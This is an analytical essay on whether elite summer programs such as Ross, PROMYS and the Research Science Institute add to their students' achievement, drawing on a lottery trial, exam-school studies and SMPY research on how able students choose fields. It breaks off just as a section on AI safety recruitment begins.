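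Defant and colleagues later regretted discarding the solved problems so quickly, because a student could have started from the AI's solution. They had more success with open-ended projects, such as exploring the properties of a newly defined object, though these suited some students better than others. They also saw students waste effort on unpromising AI-suggested conjectures and give up on problems too early because AI had labeled them difficult. If judging which questions are worth pursuing is becoming a larger part of research, the last part of the number-wheel problem may be the most useful thing in the Ross application.

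### Size, price and financial aid

| | Ross | PROMYS | Research Science Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Students in 2026 | About 60 first-years at each of two sites | About 80 | 100 |
| Usual age or grade | 15–18 | 14–18 | Summer after grade 11 |
| Price in 2026 | $7,500 | Up to $8,000 | Free |
| Financial aid | Based on need, for accepted students | Free for U.S. families earning under $80,000, other aid based on need | Not needed for fees |
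| Share of applicants accepted | About 15% (2023) | Around 10% (outside estimate) | About 5% (2018) |

The Ross Program's *Application & Financial Aid* says the camp hopes to give every accepted student enough support to attend, but can rarely help international students with travel. PROMYS's *Quick Facts for Students* puts the true cost at more than $10,000 per student, with donors paying the difference. At that rate, a camp for 80 students would cost more than $800,000 a summer.

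### From student to counselor

A first-year student at Ross or PROMYS can apply to return the next summer. PROMYS doesn't require returning applicants to submit a problem set, a transcript or a recommendation. In 2026 it offered returning students three advanced seminars and several mentored research projects, and expected them to review number theory and act as role models for the first-years. University students can't attend as students, but they can apply to be counselors. PROMYS's counselors are undergraduates, while Ross invites undergraduates in mathematics and graduate students to apply. A 15-year-old could therefore spend four or five summers at the same camp, first as a student and later as a counselor.

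The camps depend on counselors because sixty first-years who each write several proofs a day produce far more than a professor could read. Each Ross site has 12 to 15 counselors, so each counselor has only four or five first-years. PROMYS has about three students per counselor. Its counselors live on the same floors as the students and, where possible, close to the ones they mentor.

Counselors are also fairly cheap. PROMYS Europe, the Oxford offshoot, gives them a stipend, meals and accommodation. They help with problem sets, look after students' wellbeing, organise social activities and study mathematics with one another. A counselor who has recently taken the course may be better than a professor at guessing why a student is stuck. Explaining flaws in students' proofs also gives counselors good practice at finding flaws in their own.

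A new camp has no former students to hire as counselors. PROMYS avoided this problem because its founders already knew the method from Ross, but founders without that background would need to borrow counselors or spend a few summers training them.

Students usually attend the Research Science Institute after grade 11, and high-school seniors can't apply, according to the Center for Excellence in Education's *Applications Being Accepted for 2025 Research Science Institute* (2024). Hardly anyone can therefore return as a student, but alumni often come back much later as staff. In 2015, the director and four of the seven academic professors were alumni. That director, the physicist Andrew Charman, attended in 1986 and will also run the new Stanford site, as the center announced in *Research Science Institute at MIT Will Expand to Stanford in 2027* (2026). The institute's students can see what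 an alumnus does at 45, while students at Ross and PROMYS live with people who may have been first-years three summers earlier.

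## What the programs add to the talent they select

The recruitment argument depends on intensive programs making able students achieve more than they otherwise would. The alumni records of Ross, PROMYS and the Research Science Institute can't show whether this happens, so the best evidence comes from elsewhere, especially a randomized trial of summer programs at a technical university.

### What the camps report about their alumni

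PROMYS at least gives a rate when it claims that about half of its alumni earn doctorates. The Center for Excellence in Education, the parent body of the Research Science Institute, mostly names individuals. The institute had nearly 3,000 alumni by 2018, and the agenda for the center's anniversary weekend named 14 of them, less than 0.5%, as speakers or moderators. They included Feng Zhang, who helped develop the gene-editing technology CRISPR, Ben Silbermann, a co-founder of Pinterest, and Lauren Williams, a professor of mathematics at Harvard.

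One of the center's counts is closer to a test of what the institute adds. In 2022 the Regeneron Science Talent Search, a research competition for high-school seniors, named 300 "scholars" from 1,804 applications. Center for Excellence in Education (2022) announced that 24 of the 300 had attended the institute the summer before. The center's president said that the institute "clearly prepares students for success".

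It is impressive that one summer program supplied 8% of the scholars, but the announcement doesn't give the number of institute students who entered. If 80 entered, 30% of them became scholars, a little under twice the rate among other entrants. If only 40 entered, 60% became scholars, almost four times that rate. In either case, the institute had already chosen these students for their research experience, school records and science awards, and the competition's judges look for much the same things. Students also leave the institute with a research project and a written paper, which must help in a competition that requires a research project. That would be an effect of the program, though on a contest held a few months later and not on a career.

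Surveys of alumni have a different weakness, which is that they count only people who choose to answer. Rockefeller University's *Rockefeller Outreach shares insights on how to keep young students in science* describes a February 2026 survey that 63 alumni of its summer research program for high-school students volunteered to answer. All 63 had chosen majors in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). Nationally, 40% to 60% of students who start college intending to major in these fields don't finish a degree in them. The two results can't be compared directly, because the survey counted alumni who pursued a STEM major, which is easier than completing one.

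### A camp with no effect

Suppose that 800 students apply for 80 places at a camp, and that 160 of the applicants (20%) will earn a doctorate whether or not they attend. The camp rates the applicants and admits the top 80. Its teaching has no effect on anyone's career. The share of its alumni who earn doctorates then depends only on how closely the ratings track whatever it is that leads people to a doctorate:

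| Correlation between rating and tendency to earn a doctorate | Alumni with doctorates | Rejected applicants with doctorates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 17% |
| 0.7 | 69% | 15% |

(The calculation assumes that both follow a normal distribution.)

With a correlation of 0.5, this useless camp matches PROMYS's record. That would be a good correlation for an admissions procedure, but not an absurd one for a procedure that asks teenagers to spend weeks on difficult proofs. A camp that picked its 80 students at random from the 800 could also report 51%, if it led 31 of every 100 to earn doctorates they would not otherwise have earned. Nobody could distinguish the two camps by their alumni alone. Among rejected applicants, 17% would earn doctorates in the first case and 20% in the second, but that difference would only help someone who already knew that the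 rate without the camp was 20%.

### A lottery for places

The surest way to separate selection from teaching is to hand out places by lottery. Cohodes, Ho and Robles (2022), in *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees*, did this with 2,084 applicants to three programs at an elite technical university in the northeastern United States, which they do not name. The programs were mainly for students from groups with few members in science and engineering. All three took place between the last two years of high school, in 2014, 2015 and 2016:

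- a six-week residential program, with courses in mathematics, physics, life sciences and humanities based on the university's first-year curriculum
- a one-week residential program built around an engineering project
- a six-month online program with a five-day visit to the campus.

The researchers used college records to see who had earned which degree within six years of leaving high school. The table gives their main estimates from the 2024 revision of the paper, in percentage points with standard errors in parentheses.

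| Outcome | No offer | Six-week program | One-week program | Online program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any bachelor's degree | 77% | +2.5 (3.6) | +8.8 (3.8) | +4.0 (1.9) |
| Degree from the host university | 4% | +15.9 (3.6) | +4.5 (3.7) | +3.6 (1.9) |
| Degree from any elite college | 43% | +11.5 (6.1) | +14.8 (5.4) | +9.4 (3.7) |
| STEM degree | 52% | +11.5 (6.3) | +11.5 (5.5) | +2.8 (2.2) |

These are the effects of offering a student a place. Since 87% of students offered a place in the six-week program accepted it, the effect of attending on STEM degrees is slightly larger, about 13 percentage points instead of 11.5.

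By this estimate, about 64 of every 100 students offered a place in the six-week program earned a STEM degree, and 52 of them would have done so anyway. A program that advertised the 64 would take credit for about five times as many graduates as it had added. An increase of 12 is still large for six weeks of teaching, if it is real. Given the standard error, the plausible range is roughly −1 to +24 percentage points, so the program could have had no effect on STEM degrees or twice the estimated effect.

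A further uncertainty comes from the way the lottery worked. The university wanted its strongest applicants to get something, so it drew lots among them only to decide which of the three programs each would attend. It drew lots among the other applicants to decide who would get the online program and who would get nothing. Hence nobody in the strongest group went without an offer, and the comparison between six weeks and nothing has to go through the online program:

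1. Among the strongest applicants, an offer from the six-week program raised STEM degrees by 8.8 points more than an offer from the online program did (standard error 6.6).
2. Among the others, an offer from the online program raised them by 3.0 points compared with no offer (2.2).
3. Adding the two gives 11.8 points. A second method, which analyses all the applicants together, gives the 11.5 in the table.

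This sum is correct only if the online program helped both groups equally. Cohodes and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing higher-rated and lower-rated applicants within each group, and found no consistent pattern. The online program helped higher-rated applicants more on one outcome, graduating from an elite college. If that also holds for the strongest group, the estimates for the six-week program are too low on that outcome. Neither of the two steps is statistically significant on its own for STEM degrees.

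The main results held up when the researchers dropped each year's applicants in turn. Cohodes, Ho and Robles (2026) have since published the trial in the *Journal of Human Resources* as *Diversifying the STEM Pipeline*. *Residential versus Online?* (Cohodes, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a shorter paper on the same applicants, concludes that only the in-person programs increased the number of STEM degrees. The table shows the same pattern, but the direct comparisons between in-person and online programs are too imprecise to justify dismissing online teaching.

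The one-week residential program seems to have done as much as the six-week one, which is perhaps the most awkward result for a camp organiser. Both raised STEM degree attainment by 11.5 points. The online program, which was the cheapest, came close to the six-week program on elite degrees. The trial was too small to show that the programs were equally good, but it offers no evidence that the benefits depend on the extra five weeks.

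### Better applications

The programs do not seem to have worked by making students better at mathematics or more interested in science. In a survey shortly afterwards, 93% of students in every group planned to major in a STEM field. When the survey included a calculus question, 22% of students who had not been offered a place answered it correctly. The six-week program improved on this by about 3 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Students from the programs reported better study habits, but their confidence did not change.

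The biggest change was in where students applied to college. About 32% of the students without an offer applied to the host university, compared with 78% of those with a six-week offer. The university admitted about 47% of the applicants from the six-week program, compared with 19% of the applicants without an offer. Part of the difference in admission rates could come from a signal to the university, whose admissions staff help choose the summer students. Students from all three programs also applied more often to other technical universities, where that signal should count for less.

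Better colleges have higher graduation rates, and Cohodes and colleagues checked whether this alone could explain the gains. They assigned each student the average graduation rate of the student's college. For the online program, the predicted rise in graduation within six years almost exactly matched the actual rise. For the six-week program, the actual rise was only about half the predicted one, although the estimates are too imprecise to conclude much from the gap. STEM degrees increased by more than college choice would predict, so the programs may also have helped students stay in science during college.

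The survey evidence is weaker than the degree records, because 85% to 90% of the students with offers answered the first survey and only 65% of the others did. The host university's own records of applications and admissions don't have this problem. They suggest that a good part of the benefit came from showing able students that they could get into a better college. A funder could do much of that with visits, mentoring and help with applications.

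### How similar the students were

In some respects the six-week program closely resembles an elite camp. Admission is selective, with about 80 offers a year, and students live in dormitories and are taught partly by current undergraduates. Applicants in the lottery averaged 1.9 standard deviations above the national mean in mathematics, roughly the top 3%, and those with a six-week offer averaged 2.1. The university's first-year students started from about the same level, since a quarter of them scored below 1.9.

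Students at Ross or PROMYS are probably stronger in mathematics than those in the trial, though neither camp selects by test score. They are also likely to have had more help. In the trial, 39% of students qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches and 24% had no parent who had attended a four-year college. A student who spent April on PROMYS's admission problems, and whose parents are engineers, may well have planned to apply to MIT before the summer began, in which case the main benefit found in the trial would be worth little to that student.

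However, the trial's comparisons don't fit this explanation very well. Students who did not qualify for subsidized lunches gained more than those who did, especially in degrees from elite colleges and in STEM degrees. Cohodes and colleagues suggest that students with more money may find it easier to act on what they learn, for example because they worry less about the cost of college. These subgroups are small, but the result is a reason not to assume that camps do nothing for well-off students.

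The trial also has data only on bachelor's degrees so far, not on doctorates or research careers. Most of the additional STEM degrees were in engineering, which could lead to more researchers or only to more engineers. The trial is much better at detecting changes in a common outcome, such as earning a STEM degree (52% of students without an offer did), than in one that only a few percent of people achieve.

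### Selective schools

A camp surrounds its students with other very able teenagers, and alumni often say that this mattered more than the lectures. If able classmates raise achievement on their own, the effect should be easy to find at schools that admit students by exam and teach them for several years.

*The Elite Illusion* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist and Pathak, 2012) tests whether six selective schools, including the Boston Latin School and New York's Stuyvesant High School, improve their students' later results. It uses a regression discontinuity design, comparing applicants just above an admission cut-off with applicants just below it. The two groups are nearly the same in ability and family background, but only those above the cut-off get a place. If they do much better in later years, the school is the likely reason. The Boston sample covers public-school students who applied to enter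 seventh grade between 1997 and 2008 or ninth grade between 2001 and 2007.

Applicants who just cleared the Brooklyn Technical High School cut-off typically moved from schools at about the 30th percentile of New York schools, by average SAT score, to one at about the 99th. But getting in had little effect on their state test scores, SAT scores, Advanced Placement exam results, or the quality of the college they attended. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues describe most of their estimates as reasonably precise and say they can rule out even fairly modest effects of better classmates. They cite an independent study of the New York schools by Dobbie and Fryer that also found no effect on college enrollment or quality.

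There were exceptions. Minority students in Boston seem to have gained modestly in high-school English, and a small group of ninth-grade applicants did better on the SAT. But Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues found little sign that students well above the cut-offs benefited more than those close to them. Elsewhere, selective schools in Romania and in Trinidad and Tobago seem to raise test scores, those in Britain seem to do so only slightly, and a lottery-based study in China found no gain from selective middle schools.

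Students at the cut-offs of the most selective exam schools are probably closer in ability to camp students than most students in the summer trial were. They also got several years of selective schooling, while a camp lasts six weeks. But exam schools largely teach the material that standard tests cover, and strong students would learn much of it anywhere. A student could learn to write a rigorous proof at Ross without raising their SAT score. The exam-school results are therefore good evidence that clever classmates do not automatically raise test scores, but only weak evidence about the effects of teaching that no ordinary school provides.

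### Separate classes for high achievers

Younger children have benefited more clearly in at least one case. *Can Tracking Raise the Test Scores of High-Ability Minority Students?* (Card and Giuliano, 2016) examines a large urban district in which any school with at least one gifted fourth-grader had to open a separate class for gifted children and high achievers. Most of the seats went to children who did not meet the definition of gifted, in order of their test scores from the previous year. David Card and Laura Giuliano compared children who ranked just high enough for a seat with those just below, and also compared schools and year groups with and without such a class.

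NBER's *Tracking the Gifted Boosts High-Achieving Minorities* (2016) reports that Black and Hispanic children in separate classes gained 0.5 standard deviations in fourth-grade reading and mathematics, enough to move a child from the 84th percentile to the 93rd. The effect on white children was small.

These children were about nine, had good but not extraordinary scores, and spent a whole school year in the class, so the result is weak evidence about a mathematics camp for 16-year-olds. It does show that harder teaching can raise the achievement of able children, and that the gain can depend heavily on who they are. Black and Hispanic children may have gained more because their ordinary classes had served them less well. Given this result and the exceptions in Boston, programs probably add the most for students whose schools have offered them little, although the summer trial found larger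 gains among students who did not qualify for subsidized lunches.

### Skipping a grade

SMPY's researchers have studied acceleration for decades, and SMPY's participants are the closest in ability to the students at elite camps. The researchers could not assign children to skip a grade by lottery, so they matched each accelerated child with others who looked similar beforehand. *When Less Is More* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) compares the adult scientific accomplishments of mathematically precocious people who skipped a grade with those of similar people who did not. A 2010 paper by Wai and co-authors relates accomplishments over 25 years to "educational dose", its term for the amount of advanced science and mathematics education a student had received.

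The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth lists both papers under "Educational Efficacy of Acceleration", along with two ten-year follow-ups that Swiatek and Benbow published in 1991. One follow-up compares accelerated students with others of equal ability. The other follows participants in a fast-paced mathematics course, which is much closer to what a summer program offers.

Matching accounts only for the differences that researchers have measured, and children who skip a grade probably differ in ways that no questionnaire captures. Usually somebody had to ask for the skip, perhaps a determined parent or a bored child, and the school had to agree. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of able children who are unusually driven will publish research as adults, compared with 10% of other able children, whether or not they skip a grade. If 70% of the grade skippers are driven but only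 40% of the matched children are, then 24% of the skippers will publish, compared with 18% of the matched group. Grade skipping would appear to raise the publication rate by a third, even though it had no effect.

Self-selection is a worse problem when measuring the effect of the amount of advanced education, because students who like science choose more of it and are also more likely to become scientists. Comparing people at the same age adds another complication, because someone who skipped a grade may have started a career a year earlier and had an extra year to publish. That extra year is a real advantage of acceleration, but it is not the same as becoming a better scientist, and a six-week camp usually doesn't provide it.

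The evidence on well-being is useful mainly for reassuring the many parents and teachers who fear that children who study with older classmates will be lonely or unhappy. Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow followed gifted students for 35 years and called such concerns "fruitless" in the title of their 2021 paper. Schools and parents probably did not accelerate the children who seemed least ready, so the finding applies to children whom adults had judged ready. Extending it to every child with a high score would be risky.

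Comparing attendees with other applicants removes some of the differences in motivation, since everyone compared wanted to attend. Becker, Rouse and Chen (2016) made this comparison for the American Economic Association's summer program for minority students in *Can a summer make a difference?*, and also adjusted for the applicants' backgrounds. According to Cohodes and colleagues, evaluations of this kind, including one of a summer program for future doctors and dentists, generally find that participants are more successful in the program's field. But the applicants who did not attend may still have been weaker, or may have preferred to do something else.

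### How a camp could measure its effect

None of the camps' alumni figures compare admitted students with applicants who were narrowly rejected. That comparison is possible, but a lottery would be better. A camp with 80 places could choose the 160 best applicants, admit half of them at random, and compare how the two groups had fared ten or fifteen years later.

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that 20% of the applicants who lose the lottery reach some career outcome, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and that the camp raises this to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs about

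(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

people in each group. The first factor comes from the significance level and the 80% chance, which statisticians call the power of the study. The second measures how much the outcomes vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the effect, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people:

| Change in the outcome | People needed in each group | Summers at a camp of 80 |
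|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 30% | 290 | 4 |
| From 20% to 25% | 1,090 | 14 |
| From 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 29 |

The last row applies to a small field that only a few alumni would enter. A single camp could double the number of its students who go into such a field and never be able to show that it had.

Even the first row is optimistic, because some students will turn down their places and some who lose the lottery will go to another camp. If 87% of the winners attend, as in the six-week program, and 30% of the losers find an equally good camp elsewhere, the gap in attendance shrinks from 100 percentage points to 57. The study would then need about 890 people in each group, or more than 11 summers. Several camps could shorten this by running the same lottery and pooling their results.

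Organisers might also hate leaving their favourite applicant to chance. They could admit the top 40 outright and draw lots for the other 40 places among the next 80 applicants, much as the university in the trial kept a few places out of its lottery in 2014. The study would then take twice as many summers, and its result would apply only to applicants in the middle of the list.

A study of near misses would need only old admissions ratings, not a lottery. But the applicants just above the line are still slightly better than those just below it. In the example of the camp with no effect and a correlation of 0.5, comparing all the alumni with all the rejected applicants gives a false effect of about 35 percentage points. Comparing the 40 lowest-rated students admitted with the 40 highest-rated rejected reduces this to 7 points, and comparing 10 with 10 reduces it to less than 2. But with 10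 students a year on each side of the line, it would take 29 years to reach 290 on each side. PROMYS and the Research Science Institute have both run for longer than that, so they could do such a study if they kept their ratings and their criteria didn't change too much. With a regression discontinuity design, researchers could use more applicants each year and correct for the trend in ratings.

Finding the applicants again would be fairly easy. Cohodes and colleagues traced theirs through the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrollment and degree records from American colleges, and Rockefeller University has enrollment data on 6,814 past applicants to its programs. Web searches like SMPY's could add doctorates, publications and jobs. If a camp started a lottery in 2027 and ran it for four summers, a 16-year-old in the last group would turn 27 in 2041. The applicants whom the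 camps narrowly accepted or rejected in the 1990s are already in their forties.

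## What decides which field talented students enter

A recruiter for a field needs to know why very able students choose one subject over another, and how settled that choice is when they arrive at a camp.

### Ability tilt

Two children with the same total score can differ greatly in ability tilt, the gap between their mathematical and verbal scores. Suppose that at age 12 Clara scores 700 on SAT-M and 500 on SAT-V, while David scores 600 on both. Clara has a strong mathematical tilt, and David has a slight verbal tilt because a score of 600 was rarer on SAT-V than on SAT-M at that age. Researchers therefore usually measure tilt in standard deviations rather than raw points.

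Tilt matters even among people who are equally good at mathematics. *Mathematically Facile Adolescents with Math-Science Aspirations* (Webb, Lubinski and Benbow, 2002) describes a comparison among 320 members of Cohort 3. One group had mathematics scores at least one standard deviation above their verbal scores, and the other had more even scores. The two groups had nearly the same average SAT-M score, but in both sexes the tilted group was much more likely to pursue degrees in mathematics and science. The students with even scores could presumably have done the same degrees, but they had other good options.

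Lubinski and Benbow report that the same holds for adult work. In both Cohort 3 and Duke's group, people who went on to literary and verbal work had tended to be stronger verbally at 13, while those who contributed to science and technology had tended to be stronger in mathematics. They also cite a 2007 paper by Park, Lubinski and Benbow as evidence that the pattern of abilities, not only their level, matters over several decades.

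Spatial ability improves the prediction. In the late 1970s SMPY gave spatial tests to 563 talent-search participants in the top 1%. By age 48, 160 of them had a patent or a refereed publication:

- 65 had published in STEM subjects
- 35 had published in biology or medicine
- 27 had published in the arts, humanities, law or social sciences
- 33 had a patent but no publication.

Mathematical and verbal scores from age 13 explained 10.5% of the variance among these four groups, and adding spatial scores raised this to 18%. That is noteworthy over 35 years, as Lubinski and Benbow say, but 82% remains unexplained. The people with STEM publications also tended to be high on all three abilities, so a recruiter who wants researchers should not just look for students with the most uneven abilities.

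The same pattern appears outside gifted groups. Project Talent tested about 400,000 American high-school students in 1960. Those who later earned degrees in engineering, physical science, mathematics or computer science had been better at spatial than verbal problems, while those who earned degrees in nearly every other field, including biology, had been better at verbal problems.

Tilt may partly result from interest, since a child who loves mathematics will have spent more time on it by age 12. This doesn't affect how well tilt predicts a student's field, but it matters to anyone who hopes to change a student's direction, because interests and abilities that have reinforced each other for years are probably harder to shift than either alone.

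### Interests and values at 13

SMPY also gave some of its participants the Study of Values, a questionnaire about the relative importance of six kinds of value: theoretical, economic, aesthetic, social, political and religious. The researchers used the answers in three steps:

1. They combined each person's SAT scores and values at 13 into two weighted sums, one for a mathematical and scientific pattern and one for a verbal and humanistic pattern.
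2. They chose the weights that best separated people who later had degrees in STEM, in the humanities and in other subjects.
3. They kept those weights and checked whether the same sums also separated people by occupation at 33 and by type of eminence at about 50.

Keeping the weights fixed is a real strength of this method, because researchers who choose new weights for every outcome can fit almost anything.

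Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow (2019) carried out the last step with 677 people in *Psychological Constellations Assessed at Age 13 Predict Distinct Forms of Eminence*. They counted people as eminent if they had rare careers, such as full professors at research-intensive universities, Fortune 500 executives, distinguished judges and award-winning journalists. About 12%, or roughly 80 people, qualified. The eminent scientists, the eminent humanists and social scientists, and the people eminent in other fields had different average sums at age 13. Bernstein and colleagues then repeated the analysis with 605 of the graduate students in Cohort 5, 20% of whom had become eminent in STEM. The same mathematical and scientific sum distinguished those 20% from the others.

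These results are group averages. Lubinski and Benbow's summary gives no rate of correct predictions for individuals, and such a rate would be rather uncertain with about 80 eminent people in three categories. The sums also indicate the kind of eminence better than the chance of it. A recruiter who finds a 13-year-old with the scientific pattern knows the child is more likely to succeed in science than in literature, but 88% of the group did not become eminent in anything.

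Lubinski and Benbow report that precocious children's answers to interest and value questionnaires are quite stable over 15 to 20 years. The Vanderbilt Kennedy Center quotes Benbow as concluding from this kind of research that it makes sense to help gifted children develop early in the fields that suit them, "if they so choose".

### Students who planned to study science

Webb and colleagues followed 1,110 people from SMPY's 1970s cohorts who at 18 had planned to major in mathematics or science, a category that includes engineering, computing and medical science. Of these, 892 earned a degree in those fields and 218 (20%) earned one in another field, most often business, economics or a social science. More women than men switched fields (26% compared with 17%).

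| | Men who stayed | Men who left | Women who stayed | Women who left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 633 | 127 | 259 | 91 |
| SAT-M in high school | 723 | 688 | 674 | 656 |
| SAT-V in high school | 609 | 576 | 613 | 603 |
| Tilt in raw points | 114 | 112 | 61 | 53 |
| Advanced mathematics and science courses (out of 5) | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Favorite course was in mathematics or science | 86% | 67% | 82% | 73% |
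| PhD by 33 | 14% | 5% | 8% | 1% |
| Career satisfaction at 33 (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.4 |

The number of advanced courses a student chose to take in high school was the best single predictor of leaving, explaining 6.6% of the variance. Favorite course and social values added a little over 3%, and the two SAT scores together added only about 1%.

Together, these predictors explained only about 11% of the variance. By a rough calculation that assumes normal distributions, among the fifth of students with the highest predicted risk of leaving science, about 42% would leave. That is twice the average rate, but most of these students would still stay.

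Webb and colleagues think tilt helps explain why more women left, because the men's scores were more tilted toward mathematics. Their averages within each sex give this little support. Men who left had almost exactly the same tilt as men who stayed, and among women the difference was 8 points. Tilt may have had most of its effect before age 18, when students with strong verbal abilities chose other majors and so never entered the sample. The high-school SAT is also a poor measure of tilt in this group, since many of the best mathematicians must have scored close to the maximum of 800.

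Only 86 people explained why they had changed majors, and each could give several reasons. Among them, 78% said their interests had changed, 39% said the courses or the field were not what they had expected, 26% said the program was too difficult, and just 13% cited limited career opportunities or earnings. Based on the written answers, Webb and colleagues suggest that some of the students whose interests changed may have discovered what they had wanted all along.

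By age 33, 17% of those who had left (about 30 people) were working in a mathematical or scientific occupation, mostly computing or medicine. Webb and colleagues say this casts doubt on the common belief that returning is very hard. But 26% of those who had finished a science degree (almost 200 people) were working outside science by then.

Combining Webb and colleagues' figures for the 937 people with a known occupation shows where everyone ended up:

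| Occupation at 33 | Share |
|---|---|
| Engineering | 21% |
| Executive and managerial jobs | 21% |
| Mathematics and computing | 14% |
| Medicine, dentistry and similar professions | 11% |
| University teaching in mathematics or science | 5% |
| Natural science | 5% |
| Law | 3% |
| Everything else | 20% |

These people had all scored in about the top 1% for their age and had planned at 18 to study mathematics or science. Yet as many became managers as engineers, and only one in twenty was a professor in a scientific subject.

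### Women, men and working hours

The original SMPY sample had 1.8 men for every woman. The ratio was 2.2 among the study's participants, all of whom had planned a science major, and 2.4 among those who completed one. By age 33, it was about 2.7 in mathematical and scientific occupations, or about 4 excluding medicine and other health professions. Much of the gap outside the health professions was visible at 18, when 43% of the men and 23% of the women planned to study engineering, while the women more often chose biology and medical science.

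SMPY's researchers attribute these differences largely to abilities and preferences. Precocious women tend to have more even scores and broader interests, so they have more fields to choose from. In Webb and colleagues' analysis, sex alone explained only 1% of the variance in who left science, and it explained no significant additional variance once they accounted for courses, interests and scores. Lubinski and Benbow add that the women in Cohort 5, who had already entered top graduate programs in science, closely resembled the men there in abilities, interests and values.

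But the courses a student takes can depend partly on how other people treat them. Suppose teachers discourage girls from taking advanced physics, and students who skip it are more likely to leave science. An analysis comparing girls and boys who took the same number of courses would find no effect of sex, even though discouragement had caused girls to leave. The resemblance in Cohort 5 has a similar limitation, because the women in it had already chosen science and stayed.

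Leslie and colleagues argue in *Expectations of brilliance underlie gender distributions across academic disciplines* that women are scarcer in fields whose members think success requires raw talent, because people stereotype women as lacking it. In 2011 women earned 54% of American doctorates in molecular biology but only 31% of those in philosophy. Ability tilt doesn't explain this gap well, since philosophy is very verbal and should attract people with strong verbal scores.

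Leslie and colleagues surveyed more than 1,800 academics in 30 disciplines and found that their idea predicted the share of women better than three competing hypotheses did. According to the University of Illinois' *A brilliance question* (2015), the stereotype could work through other people's prejudice, women's own expectations, or both. But a survey of people already working in a field can't show whether the belief or the gender imbalance came first. Academics might describe a field as one for geniuses because most people in it are men.

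The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth asked its members in their mid-30s how many hours they worked and how many they would be willing to work in their ideal job. Lubinski and Benbow report very large individual differences, and they see long hours as one reason outstanding careers are rare. In Webb and colleagues' sample, men with science degrees worked 49 hours a week and spent 17.5 with their families, while women with science degrees worked 41 and spent 28.5 with theirs. People who had left science worked about as much as those who had stayed, so reluctance to work long hours doesn't explain why they left.

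Lubinski and Benbow regard these hours mainly as a matter of priorities, and point out that SMPY's men and women were about equally satisfied with their lives at 50. By contrast, many women in Terman's study, who had much more limited opportunities, later regretted how little they had achieved professionally. This is some evidence that SMPY's women had more of a choice. Still, a mother who says at 33 that she would work only 35 hours a week in an ideal job may be thinking of who would look after her young children, and she might answer differently if she had a different employer or husband.

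### Sponsors with a purpose

Julian Stanley started SMPY mainly to find and develop STEM talent (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006). Of the 937 people Webb and colleagues studied, 59% were in STEM occupations at 33, counting medicine and health. But they had already planned to study science, so this figure doesn't show what SMPY achieved. The effect of the National Science Foundation's support for Ross is hard to judge for the same reason, since some of the students would presumably have become scientists anyway.

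Admiral Rickover called education "our first line of defense", but the Center for Excellence in Education also lists international collaboration among its programs' aims. In 2018, 30 of the 80 students at its Research Science Institute came from other countries, which had selected them. A foreign student who returned home to do research might help international collaboration but slightly hurt American competitiveness.

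The 14 alumni listed on the center's 2018 anniversary program suggest what it considers success. Six were professors, six had founded or ran companies, one worked at Google, and one was a Navy captain and physician. These careers would satisfy a sponsor who wanted leaders in any field of science or technology, but not one who wanted nuclear engineers for the Navy.

Employers were at the same event. The hedge fund Citadel sponsored a lunch where its chief data scientist spoke, and Two Sigma, another hedge fund, sponsored the reception before the formal dinner. The drug company Regeneron sponsored the alumni reception, where its director of talent acquisition gave the welcome. The program doesn't record how many alumni joined these firms, but it shows that financial companies considered alumni worth trying to recruit.

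Firms that recruit people in their twenties have an important advantage over a funder who pays for a teenager's summer, because they can see who has become good at mathematics or programming before offering anyone a salary. The funder has paid for the students who turned out to prefer something else, and has no claim on the rest.

### Lost talent or a contribution elsewhere

Webb and colleagues object to treating every departure from science as a loss, as many people who worry about the supply of scientists do. They quote a 1999 article in *Nature* about countries "squandering half of their scientific potential" and a federal commission that described women as hemorrhaging from science and engineering. They ask why a contribution to environmental law should be worth less than one to chemistry. Lubinski and Benbow defend choosing other fields on similar grounds, since so many occupations now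 need quantitative reasoning.

Webb and colleagues' main evidence is that those who left were about as satisfied with their careers as those who stayed, and earned about as much. This is good evidence that leaving did not harm those who left, but much weaker evidence about the effect on society, since neither satisfaction nor income measures what a career does for others. A trader and a mathematician could be equally happy even if one does far more for others.

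The answer also depends on who else would have done the job. A brilliant applicant adds little by joining a law firm that could have hired someone nearly as good, but could add a lot as the eleventh person working on an important problem in a small research field. Lubinski and Benbow are right that ability used outside science isn't wasted, but it can be more useful in some fields than in others.

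### What a few weeks can change

The third premise of the recruitment argument is that recruiters can draw able students toward a chosen field. SMPY's evidence suggests this is unlikely for a big change of direction, such as from literature to mathematics. Abilities and values at 13 already partly predict the field in which a person will succeed, and by 18 the student has also made years of course choices. Most applicants to summer programs have already chosen between such broad fields. In the lottery trial, for example, nearly all the students surveyed planned to major in a STEM subject, whether or not they got a place.

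A smaller change of direction is more plausible. The 1,110 students had similar plans at 18 and went into engineering, computing, medicine and management, so an interest in science evidently doesn't settle which field a student enters. Recruiters can't influence everything the predictors fail to explain, since some of it is luck, family circumstances and measurement error. But a student can't plan a career in a field she has never heard of, and a few weeks are enough to explain what its researchers do and introduce her to some of them. Some students may also find out in that time that they dislike the work. This would be useful to them, even if it disappoints the sponsor, since 39% of those who explained their change of major had found the field or its courses different from what they expected.

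The new interest then has to last. Suppose a camp persuades ten 16-year-olds to plan a career in a small technical field, and they are as steady as the students Webb and colleagues studied, who were already 18. About six of the ten would be working in any mathematical, scientific or medical occupation at 33, and fewer would be in the camp's chosen field. Most of the others would leave during college or after graduating, so a sponsor would probably keep more of them by paying for internships and supervisors at that stage than by paying for a longer camp.

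## How AI safety funders and organisers have used the precedent

AI safety organisers have copied the older programs' basic format, bringing very able teenagers together for part of a summer, but have made little use of the research on those programs. The plans and grant reports they have published since 2012 rely mostly on personal judgment and one survey.

### Recruiting at olympiad level

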